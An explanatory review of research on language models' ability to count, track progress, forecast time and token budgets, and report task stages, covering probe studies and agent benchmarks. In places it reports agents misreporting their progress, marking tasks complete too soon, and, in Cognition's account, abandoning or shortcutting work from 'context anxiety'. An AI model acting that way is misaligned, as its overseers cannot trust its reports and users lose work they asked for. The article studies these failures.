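Qwen 2.5 32B counted ten common words correctly every time, but eleven only 5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 75 per cent at twelve and fell to zero at fifteen. When it got an odd number wrong, it tended to give a nearby even one. After writing the first "1" of "11", it gave the digit "2" a probability of 89 per cent and the correct "1" 11 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always counted too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few middling numbers. All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the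 random strings had about four times as many tokens per item, so input length was not the main difficulty.

On the lists of common words that the models got wrong, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common correct answer would have scored 11 to 26 per cent on these errors, and with randomly permuted labels the probes' overall accuracy was about 7 per cent. Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's own answer, which were right on 40 to 76 per cent of the errors. So the right number was easier to recover linearly from the final hidden state than the wrong number the model was about to write. The difference was smallest for OLMo and Llama.

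In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) report something similar for video. They cut exercise videos into clips with exactly 1 to 20 repetitions and asked models to count them. On clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of seven general-purpose models came within one repetition of the correct count 22 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a program built to count repetitions. For Cosmos-Reason2, a linear probe on the final hidden state was off by 2.5 repetitions on average, compared with 3.9 for the model's own answers. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 3.1 and 7.9. Both models' answers clustered on particular numbers.

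Clip length explains only part of the probe's advantage over the model's answers in Cosmos-Reason2. Longer clips usually contain more repetitions, so the probe might only be estimating duration. With duration held constant, however, the correlation with the true count was 0.71 for the probe and 0.33 for the model's answers.

### From a readable count to a known one

A probe's success supports a weaker claim than that these models know the right number but fail to output it. How much weaker depends on how the researchers trained the probe.

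Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that their comparison is fair because the probe is linear, like the model's own output step, and works on the same hidden state. But they trained the probe on 1,000 labelled clips, and it can only answer with a number from 1 to 20, while the model's output step is used for every task and must choose among all possible tokens. Knowing the range helps a lot, since always answering "ten" on clips with counts spread evenly from 1 to 20 would give an average error of 5, which is better than Qwen3-VL's 7.9. Cosmos-Reason2's probe had an error of 2.5, compared with 6.6 when trained on shuffled labels, so its result does reflect real information about the count. Part of its advantage over the model may still come from the training.

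They also tested animated clips in which a shape flashes or swings a set number of times in four seconds. The probes were nearly always within one of the right answer, even with 14 to 20 cycles, and the models never were. Every clip is the same length, so duration can't explain the probes' accuracy. But the models received only about 16 frames of each clip. At 20 cycles that is less than one frame per cycle, so neither the model nor the probe could have followed the individual cycles. The probe may have learned which arrangement of frames goes with which label. The exercise videos seem to be better evidence, at least for Cosmos-Reason2, which typically received 57 frames of each.

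Text probes have a related weakness. Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about ten for all of them and was never right. When they left out just one length, such as 12, and trained on the lengths around it, the probe got the missing length right more than 70 per cent of the time. It could therefore fill a gap between known lengths, but it hadn't found a quantity that keeps growing with the list. The probes in Dai and Fan's experiment were also trained only on shorter lists, so some of the decline in their readings past the boundary could come from the probe rather than the model.

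The same mistake in two models may also have different causes. Gemma 2 27B turns odd counts into even ones much as Qwen does. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct this by reversing and halving the output of one late MLP layer, which in Qwen appeared to push the answer towards the wrong digit. This corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the odd-number errors in two Qwen models but only about 5 per cent of Gemma's, although an earlier test on eight errors per model had suggested it would fix most of them in both Qwen and Gemma. Even in Qwen 32B, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A change that fixed the errors without spoiling correct answers would be better evidence that the model had a correct count internally.

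Yet the models can count these lists. When prompted to enumerate the items before answering, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time on lists of 10 to 15 items. Enumeration fails on a long row of identical letters but works here, probably because the lists are short and the items are different words. These results don't show that the models already had an internal count that failed to reach the answer, since numbering the items creates a new count in the text.

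The best example of an internal count that a model demonstrably uses comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives tokens of varying lengths rather than characters. The researchers found that it adds up the token lengths and represents the total as a position along a curve in its hidden states. Attention then relates this position to the line width to estimate the space left, and the model breaks the line if the next word won't fit. Interventions on these representations supported this account, and the researchers found character sequences that disrupt the count.

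This evidence is stronger than a probe score because it follows the count from input to decision. A curved representation might also explain why linear probes do badly outside their training range, although nobody has shown that the models in the list experiments use one. But line breaking is an unusually favourable case, because the count restarts at every line and ordinary text prediction rewards a model for getting it right.

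*Representation in large language models* requires a state to carry information that the model can exploit if it is to count as a representation. The line position meets this standard, and so does the running count in the open-weight models whose answers shifted when researchers edited it. When models answered wrongly in the list and video experiments, the network still contained the true count, but that count has not so far met the requirement that the model can exploit it. Whether the model could ever report it by introspection is a separate question.

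### Items in a prompt and steps in a task

An agent's steps rarely resemble a row of identical letters, because the agent takes them one at a time and most produce different text, such as a command and its result. None of these experiments asked a model how many actions it had carried out itself. The closest were the reasoning traces in which a model had to stop copying at the right point, though probes for progress through a chain of thought are more relevant. An agent that retries the same command or clicks "next page" forty times might run into the counting limit, but this hasn't been tested.

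Dai and Fan do offer some evidence that counting capacity is connected with longer work. They compared it with the time horizons published by the organisation METR, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for general capability. They found it by searching 66 benchmarks, and it held after they corrected for that search. It is less certain that counting capacity improves predictions. Adding it to a general capability index raised the share of variance explained in models from unseen companies from 81 to 90 per cent, but the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero.

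Some of the paper's other results suggest the opposite. Over three successive Claude Opus releases, counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 while scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, rose. The paper describes the link between counting and long-running work as a hypothesis, and states that it hasn't shown counting to be either necessary or sufficient for such work.

A further experiment suggests why the link might be weak. The researchers gave Gemma 4 26B a history in which objects swap places, then altered the hidden states at the last swap to match a different history. When the model answered immediately, 28 to 59 per cent of its answers moved towards the other history, compared with 13 to 39 per cent after a dummy edit. When it could reason first, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. An agent with a readable log could presumably do the same.

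## Estimating how much of a task remains

Unlike the file migration, a mathematics problem has no fixed plan. The model might reach the answer in the next paragraph or discover a mistake and start again, and the fraction of the task it has completed depends on which happens.

### Progress through a chain of thought

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* offers a definition for this situation. For a model that has written k tokens of reasoning,

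progress = k / (k + expected remaining length)

The expected remaining length is an average over all the continuations the model could produce from that point. Many continuations are possible because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

Suppose a model has written 4,000 tokens. It is 80 per cent done if it finishes after another 1,000, 50 per cent done if it needs another 4,000, and 25 per cent done if it needs another 12,000. All three continuations start from the same text, so the text can't determine which figure is right. If they are equally likely, the expected remaining length is about 5,667 tokens, and dividing 4,000 by the expected total of 9,667 gives 41 per cent. But researchers usually score an estimate against the one run that happened, so even the best possible estimate will often be off.

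To find out how much this matters, the researchers took 500 mathematics traces from each of three small reasoning models, cut each trace at six places, and had the model continue eight times from every cut. The progress values implied by the different continuations differed from their average by only 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and about 6 points for the two smaller models, compared with 19 points in the example above. So once these models had written part of a solution, the length of the rest was fairly settled. That length may still be hard to predict, because the researchers measured it by running the continuations, while a model that has to give a percentage must do so before it has written the rest.

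The researchers then tested whether hidden states contain this information. They collected the models' reasoning traces on about 25,000 mathematics questions, divided each trace into ten equal parts, and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from, using its hidden state. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9 per cent of the time, with an average error of about one part. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had excluded from training, its accuracy fell to 21.2 per cent.

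They caution that the probes may be detecting token position rather than progress. A hidden state can reflect how many tokens came before it. If most traces run to about 8,000 tokens, a probe that detects position can place token 4,000 in the middle without any information about the mathematics. Such a probe would do badly on much longer traces, as these probes did. That result isn't conclusive evidence that they detect position, since the probes for counts also did badly outside their training range.

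A comparison with simple rules based on position and typical length gives some evidence that the probes pick up more than those two things. On separate mathematics problems, the best of six probes for Qwen3-0.6B was off by 19 percentage points on average, and the best of four rules was off by 23. On long traces, the average errors were 15 and 22 points, but the sample included only 30 long traces.

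### Training a model to show a progress bar

The same researchers also trained the three models to print the percentage completed as they reasoned. They took worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, inserted the percentage of the text completed so far after each passage, and fine-tuned the models on the result. They scored the models by mean absolute error, the average gap between the reported and true percentages. The best version of Qwen3-4B had an error of 16.1 percentage points on mathematics.

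A progress bar that always showed 50 per cent would be off by 25 points on average if the reports came at even intervals. Qwen3-4B's bar was therefore informative but not very precise. In the paper's main results, both smaller models were off by 28 to 30 points, so the constant bar would have done slightly better.

The percentages in the training data came at fairly regular intervals, so a model that had already written 10, 20 and 30 could write 40 without regard to its reasoning. To discourage this shortcut, the researchers masked each earlier percentage during training with a probability that rose gradually from zero to one half. Masking reduced Qwen3-4B's error from 0.231 to 0.161 but made little difference to the smaller models. In a check on 50 traces, the error of the model trained with masking was about the same with all its earlier reports removed (0.167) as with them in view (0.175),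 so it doesn't seem to have been merely continuing a series of numbers.

It could still have been estimating progress from position. The researchers compared the masked Qwen3-4B with several rules that ignore the content of the reasoning, both on mathematics and on five kinds of reasoning puzzle from a test called BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The figures are mean absolute errors, so lower is better:

| Method | Mathematics | Puzzles |
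|---|---|---|
| Trained progress bar | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| Position divided by the mean length of all traces | 0.270 | 0.091 |
| Position divided by the mean length for that dataset or task | 0.238 | 0.085 |
| Position divided by the median length for that dataset or task | 0.275 | 0.061 |
| Extending the model's previous report | 0.168 | 0.157 |

The last rule estimates progress from the total length implied by the model's previous report. If the model reported 40 per cent at token 4,000, the implied total is 10,000 tokens, so the rule gives 50 per cent at token 5,000. On mathematics this was almost as accurate as asking the model again, so each new report added little to the one before. But the rule still relies on the model's earlier reports, and the bar clearly beat all the rules that used only position and typical length.

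On the puzzles, the model's reports were much less accurate than the rules. The rules had an unfair advantage because they used the lengths of the finished test runs, which nobody would have in advance. But their success shows that the puzzle traces were regular enough for length alone to give a good estimate. The model also solved only 1.8 per cent of the puzzles, and a progress bar of this kind measures how near the model is to the end of its text, which is little use to someone waiting for a correct answer.

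### Forecasting time

To estimate time in seconds or minutes, a model also needs to know how fast it runs. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a company's online service and 20 seconds on a home computer. The transcript may not show which of these applies.

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, which actually took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Estimates from two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were closer on average but did not correlate significantly with the actual times. On six agentic tasks, such as building a web page and debugging a multi-file project, estimates made beforehand were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

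The models did better at judging which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly perfect on randomly chosen pairs. Garikaparthi considered this too easy and selected 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task labelled as more difficult finished first. GPT-5 got only 2 of those right. This suggests that it judges duration by apparent difficulty, but Garikaparthi chose the pairs so that apparent difficulty would mislead, and some of the differences were small (9.4 seconds against 10.1 in one case). GPT-5 ranked ordinary tasks well, although its estimates in seconds were on the wrong scale.

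Newer agents do somewhat better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The 222 tasks came from 18 existing tests and ranged from multiple-choice questions to research projects. Each agent first forecast how many minutes it would need, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

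The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts were typically too long or too short by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Most were too long.

The forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the real times. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly adjusted their forecasts. The task was to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, and both models tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program. Opus 4.8's usual guess happened to be close to its usual running time, with an average forecast of 99 minutes and a real average of 85. GPT-5.5's average forecast was 72 minutes, but its runs took 17.5. The later result may be due as much to the tasks as to the models, because a multiple-choice question and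 a research project are easier to tell apart than two programs.

The long forecasts may come from models repeating human durations in their training data, but this can't be the whole explanation for the newer models. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer than its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Both models distinguished their own speed from a person's, but Sol in particular still didn't allow for how fast it works.

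### Missing information and unused information

A model may misjudge how much of a task remains because it lacks information that the harness can supply. It may also make this mistake because it fails to use information that is already in the transcript or that it could get by running a command.

Estimates of time already spent show the first cause most clearly. Garikaparthi asked models how long they had just taken, without giving them timestamps. GPT-4o's estimates were 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds and 30 seconds for some agentic tasks that took ten minutes.

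Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long the run had taken, with the transcript either intact or stripped of timestamps and other time cues. Sol was off by a factor of 1.07 with the intact transcript and 5.38 with the stripped one, where Fable and Astra were off by about 2.6. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short question-answering runs. Without those, the factors for stripped transcripts were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain the whole increase. Still, these agents evidently relied on the full transcript to tell how much time had passed, and could read it accurately.

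Ranking runs by how long they took may require little more than counting events. In a preliminary study, the number of visible events in a Claude Code transcript correlated with the running time at 0.91, while the agents' own estimates correlated at 0.86, so a program that counted log entries would have ranked the runs about as well as the agents did.

More information before the work starts is less useful. On the program-rebuilding tasks, Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the documentation, then after trying things out in the working environment. Their forecasts didn't consistently improve, and Sol's forecasts got longer. Either the additional material contained little information about how long the work would take, or the models couldn't use it to make better forecasts.

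An agent doesn't have to forecast anything if the user fixes how long it should work. It only has to check a clock and subtract. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to work for a full period, from just over a minute to 60 hours, and gave each agent a way to check the time. They ran almost every task at three different lengths, typically four times apart:

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor off | Change in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
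|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times longer |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times longer |

Astra followed a duration closely even though its forecasts were off by a factor of nearly three, so following a duration is a separate ability from forecasting. The harness made only a small difference. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks, Astra still adjusted to the requested time far more than Fable did.

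Fable sometimes ran over because it did not check an available clock. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the time, and answered after fifteen. Its early stops are harder to interpret when it was asked to work for a long time. It may have correctly estimated that time remained but judged the work finished. That would often have been reasonable, because on nearly two thirds of tasks it scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest.

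Stopping on time also reveals little about the work, because an agent can track the time left without having any use for it. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 included a sleep command after the agent appeared to have finished, and another 74 ended with the agent rechecking earlier work.

### Estimating the resources still needed

A fixed deadline sets how much an agent may use, but judging whether the rest of the task will fit requires a forecast. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for such a forecast at every turn of a task. They let an agent work to the end and recorded what it used. Then they replayed the transcript up to each turn, added a summary of usage so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare success impossible. Asking during a replay kept the estimates from using any of the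 task's budget.

One study tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four kinds of task. In three of them, the main budget was tokens: solving Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; answering questions that need several searches; and fixing real software bugs from SWE-bench. In the fourth, the agent managed a warehouse for 24 simulated weeks with limits on money, time and storage space.

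For runs that went on to succeed, the score for a range from L to U was

S = 1[L ≤ R ≤ U] × max(0, 1 − (U − L)/R)

where R is the amount the agent really did need. The first factor is 1 if the range contains R and 0 otherwise, and the second penalises wide ranges. If the agent needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7. A range of 500 to 900 would score nothing because it misses, and so would a range of 500 to 1,600 because it is too wide to be useful.

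The models' ranges contained the true figure at most 50 per cent of the time, a rate Gemini reached on the warehouse task. On software bugs, GPT-5.2 managed 44 per cent and Opus 4.7 managed 30. A model that gives narrow ranges will miss often, so the direction of the misses is more informative. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

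Skill at the task was only weakly correlated with skill at estimating (about 0.35). Opus 4.7 fixed the most software bugs, but Gemini was better at judging whether a run would succeed, and GPT-5.2's estimated ranges contained the true value more often.

Lin and colleagues also compared the models' warehouse estimates with a simple rule that extrapolates from the average per turn so far. If an agent has spent $30,000 in the first 3 of 12 turns, the rule gives an estimate of another $90,000 for the rest. The models mostly beat this rule for storage space, especially early on, but for money the rule was often as good.

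On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and that figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping each run as soon as the model judged success impossible would still have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings that large would be unlikely if the warnings came only near the end, so they presumably came earlier in the warehouse and software tasks, where the savings were largest. Stopping early would have saved almost nothing on the search questions.

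Each question included the usage so far, so missing information about the past can't explain these errors. The future was partly unknowable, but a training experiment suggests that the models could have made better use of the information they had. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban estimates, and its accuracy at judging whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5 per cent to about 90. They conclude that the model already had this ability and needed only the right format for its answers. That seems too strong, since fine-tuning could also have taught it which signs predict failure in Sokoban. The share of estimated ranges containing the true figure rose much less, from 10.5 to 47 per cent, and that took reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning.

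Estimators trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score. A general ability to estimate remaining work should have carried over better, so they seem mostly to have learned how much work a particular kind of task takes.

The models in this study underestimated how many tokens they would need, while GPT-5 and the agents in *AgentTime* mostly overestimated how long they would take. Both results can be right, because a model might underestimate how many tokens it will write but greatly overestimate how long each one takes. Neither study collected token and time estimates on the same run, which would test this explanation. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to conclude that models generally underestimate or overestimate their remaining work.

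### How much context is left

A harness can state exactly how much remains of a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the window includes the standing instructions, all messages and tool results, the tool descriptions, and the model's output, including its reasoning. With every response, Anthropic's service sends the harness the number of tokens used, but the model sees that number only if something writes it into the transcript.

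Without it, the model would have to estimate both the size of its context window and the length of its own transcript. The counting experiments suggest that a model cannot count tens of thousands of tokens exactly, though it may have a rough sense of length.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, receives an update on its token usage after each tool call, which should help prevent it from abandoning tasks too early. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a set of third-party notes on the documentation, adds that the total budget appears at the start of the session. If the model has used 150,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, it can therefore calculate that 50,000 remain. It can't determine from these figures whether 50,000 tokens are enough to finish the task, and Lin and colleagues found that kind of forecast to be unreliable.

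*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports how the model behaved in Devin, Cognition's coding agent. When the model judged that it was near the end of its context window, it began to summarise its progress, take shortcuts and leave tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

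Reminders in the prompt helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end. Cognition got better results by switching on a version of the model with a one-million-token window and using no more than 200,000 of those tokens. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of room.

Cognition's post is a developer's account of its own product and gives no counts or controlled comparison. It also leaves open whether Devin passed the usage updates on to the model. The precise but wrong figures may therefore have been guesses made without that information, or the model may have had the right number and not used it. The fix shows that the size of the window affected the model's behaviour, perhaps because the service reported a budget of a million tokens to the model. If so, the model did respond to the stated budget but misjudged how soon it had to finish.

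Anthropic also observed, in *Scaling Managed Agents*, that Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit. The company first considered compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary and the same agent continues. It found this insufficient, so it had the harness start a new agent with an empty context window and a written handover of the current state and next steps.

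Compaction frees space in the context window, so it should have solved the problem if the model had stopped early only because it was short of space. The problem persisted, which suggests that the model was responding to something else in the transcript, possibly the summary itself, since a summary is a sign that the session has already been long.

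## Reporting the current stage while the work is under way

To name the current stage of a task, a model only has to know whether the work has begun and whether any of it is left, which doesn't require a forecast. Many models get this wrong, most often in the middle of a task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It asked models to label the stage in their replies and compared the labels with the environment state.

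### Stage labels in a support chat

Wang and colleagues added the labels to *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test of customer-service agents. In its telecom section, a second language model plays a customer with a phone problem, such as no mobile data. Many of the section's 114 tasks combine several faults. The agent can change settings on the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone, so the agent has to ask the customer to do things like turn off airplane mode. At the end, a program checks whether the problem is fixed.

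Under the added instruction, every message to the customer has to end with one of four labels:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act, and nothing has changed yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task isn't finished |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

A program determines the correct label for a message before looking at the one the model chose. It replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state. Suppose airplane mode is on and roaming is off. While the agent is asking what the phone displays, nothing has changed, so the program accepts either of the early labels, NEEDS_INFO or READY. It accepts both because the environment state doesn't show whether the agent has enough information to act. Once the customer turns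 off airplane mode, the correct label is POST_OBS, and once the agent has enabled roaming too, it is COMPLETED. In 20 of the tasks, the agent must also hand the customer over to a human before the task counts as complete.

Eleven models ran the full set of tasks. Four of them nearly always left the label out. The other seven included it in at least 93 per cent of their messages, but how often it was correct depended heavily on the stage:

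| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude the effect of a formatting problem. Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a data format, and Sol wrapped about a third of its own. The original scoring program rejected wrapped labels, so Astra scored zero at every stage. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the wrapper and scored the replies again. The second result is the relevant one for whether the model can identify the stage, but a harness that accepted only bare labels could not have used any of Astra's replies.

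### Labels for a stage already past

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled the stage correctly before acting and after finishing, but almost never while the work was under way. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 per cent of the well-formed wrong labels were for an early stage that the task had already passed. In the rest, the model marked the task as complete too soon, an error that has more serious consequences in a final report.

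The errors tended to persist through a conversation. In conversations with at least two mid-task messages, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 mislabelled every one of those messages in 67 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 44 per cent. Accuracy also fell during the middle stage, with GPT-5.5 dropping from 22 per cent in the first fifth to 7 per cent in the last. Longer conversations also tend to involve harder tasks, so this doesn't show that length caused the errors. GPT-4.1 mislabelled the whole middle stage in 39 of 49 conversations about picture messages, which often had several faults, but in 13 of 25 about basic phone service.

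A model that reports an earlier stage may have lost its place, but it may also have had trouble choosing between labels that both seem to fit. When a phone has several faults, an agent that has dealt with one must ask more questions to find the next. NEEDS_INFO then fits because the agent is gathering information, and POST_OBS fits because something has already changed. If the customer made the change, a model might choose READY because it has changed nothing itself. The published percentages combine the two early labels, so they don't show how often either confusion could have occurred. In one GPT-5.5 conversation, the agent wrongly chose READY for both mid-task labels but kept its place well enough to fix the problem.

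GPT-6 Astra labelled all 726 mid-task messages correctly under the same instruction, so at least one model could interpret it as intended. The older models may have misinterpreted the labels or failed to detect that the task had moved to a later stage, and this result doesn't show which.

### Caution at the finish

Astra's errors came at the end of tasks, where it labelled only 65 of 135 messages correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were also less accurate there than mid-task. Wang and colleagues scored Opus 5 on 106 of the tasks and found that its accuracy was 94.7 per cent mid-task and 63.6 per cent after completion. When any of these three models mislabelled a finished task, the label was always for an earlier stage.

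Most of Astra's errors were failures to use COMPLETED. It never used the label in the 18 messages it sent after handing a customer over to a human, or in 42 others it sent before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. It labelled 65 of the remaining 75 messages correctly, or 87 per cent. The grouping is approximate because Wang and colleagues detected confirmations by searching for words such as "works" and "thanks".

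This caution seems reasonable. An agent that relies on the customer to report the phone's status may be unable to tell that service is back until the customer says so. After a handover, the agent's part is over, but the customer's problem may remain. The environment state is a good standard for whether a task is finished, but a less fair test of what the model should have known, because the model sees only the transcript.

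With each generation of the four OpenAI models in the table, accuracy rose mid-task and fell at completion. The models ran with different reasoning settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer training. The same model can also behave differently in another test. For example, Claude Opus 5 labelled finished work correctly 98.8 per cent of the time on scripted tasks.

### Five replies about a meeting

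Those scripted tasks form StageIF, a second test by Wang and colleagues. Real conversations reach each stage at different points, so the researchers used scripts to control when a report was due. They wrote 12 scenarios, six about scheduling and six about customer support. For each, they gave the model a fixed transcript that stopped at a chosen point and asked it for the next reply.

In their illustration, the user wants a meeting moved to Friday at 14:00 and then wants all the participants notified. The transcript shows that the meeting has moved, but nobody has notified the participants. The task is partly done, and a report is due. Wang and colleagues describe five possible replies:

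| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Says that notifying the participants comes next, with the label for partly done work | Correct |
| Says the same without a label | Missing report |
| Gives the right label but leaves out the closing tag | Malformed report |
| Labels the task completed | Wrong stage |
| Calls the tool that notifies the participants | Action in place of a report |

Only the fourth reply is mistaken about the stage. In the fifth, the model even seems to have kept its place, since notifying the participants is the right next step. The fifth reply is also less clearly an error than the others. The English version of the instructions requires a label on any written reply based on a tool result, forbids one on a tool call, and requires the model to confirm with the user before any consequential operation. A model that goes straight to the notifications breaks at most the confirmation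 rule, and the user has already asked for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of failure is partly a matter of following the agent's operating policy.

They therefore calculated two scores. For each reply, let M be 1 if the model wrote to the user rather than calling a tool, E be 1 if it included a report, F be 1 if the report was well formed, and V be 1 if it named the right stage. Each is otherwise 0. For replies where a report was due,

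main score = (number of replies with M × E × F × V = 1) / (number of replies)

second score = (number of replies with M × E × F × V = 1) / (number of replies with M = 1)

The second score leaves out replies in which the model made a tool call instead of reporting the stage, which makes a large difference for some models. Before the end of the task, Qwen3.6-27B scored 21 per cent on the main measure and 49 per cent on the second, close to its 55 per cent on finished tasks. Qwen3.5-35B scored 8 and 14 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent on finished tasks, so tool calls explain little of its decline.

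The main scores for the seven models in the original group were:

| Model | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.5% | 18.8% | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
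| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 54.6% |

As on τ²-bench, most of these models did worst in the middle of the task, but they failed in a different way. They reported the wrong stage in at most 13.6 per cent of replies after the first step and in less than 2 per cent at the other points. In a later batch, at the two points where the next action was pending, 48 per cent of replies were tool calls, 25 per cent had no report, 11 per cent had a malformed report, 11 per cent were correct, and about 4 per cent gave the wrong stage.

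These results are less firm than the number of replies suggests, because all 50,400 scored positions in the main experiment came from repeated runs on the same 12 scenarios. The ready stage also always comes before the action and the completed stage after it, so the test can't separate the effect of the stage from that of the transcript's length or the tools still needed. And because the script supplies the agent's earlier turns, the model is judging its place in work it didn't do.

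Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of nine models after translating the scenarios from Chinese into English, and again in six new scenarios about IT support. The IT tasks had only one step, though, so they had no partly done stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported the current stage correctly at nearly every point in the IT tasks.

### Telling the model the stage

A model can misreport the stage because it doesn't know what the stage is. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the true stage to the prompt. Six models had done significantly worse before the end of the task than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Adding the stage closed no more than a sixth of that gap, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

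In another version, the label was the same fixed word at every stage, so the model didn't need to know the stage. Scores fell in all seven models, by up to 22 points.

To report correctly in StageIF, a model has to identify the stage, write to the user rather than act, and attach a valid label. Supplying the stage in the prompt removes the first requirement, but scores hardly changed. Models might have overlooked the supplied stage, but that can't explain why a fixed label didn't help either. Most failures must therefore come from the other two requirements.

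This doesn't show that the models knew the stage before the prompt supplied it. A reply without a label isn't evidence either way, and the experimenters didn't examine the models' hidden states. The argument also doesn't apply to τ²-bench, where GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to the customer and attached well-formed labels that named the wrong stage. Nobody has tried supplying the true stage in those conversations, so the models may well not have known it.

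They may also have copied their own earlier labels. Once a conversation contains several messages labelled NEEDS_INFO, a model is likely to add another, much as earlier wrong totals made new ones more likely in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment. Copying would fit the conversations in which every mid-task label was wrong. However, the closest available test counts against this explanation. Wang and colleagues took scripted tasks that models had wrongly labelled as completed, deleted the wrong label and asked about the state again. No model was right more than 0.6 per cent of the time.

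Asking directly did help when the report was missing. The researchers collected 1,677 useful replies without labels from three models. The models added the correct label 45 per cent of the time when allowed to continue the reply, and gave the correct state about 98 per cent of the time when asked in a separate question. However, the correct answer to that question was always that the agent needed information, so a model that gave this answer by default would have scored just as well. Six models had also wrongly reported completion in 820 replies, and they repeated the error every time when asked about the state directly. Evidently, they had either misjudged the task or understood "completed" differently from the researchers.

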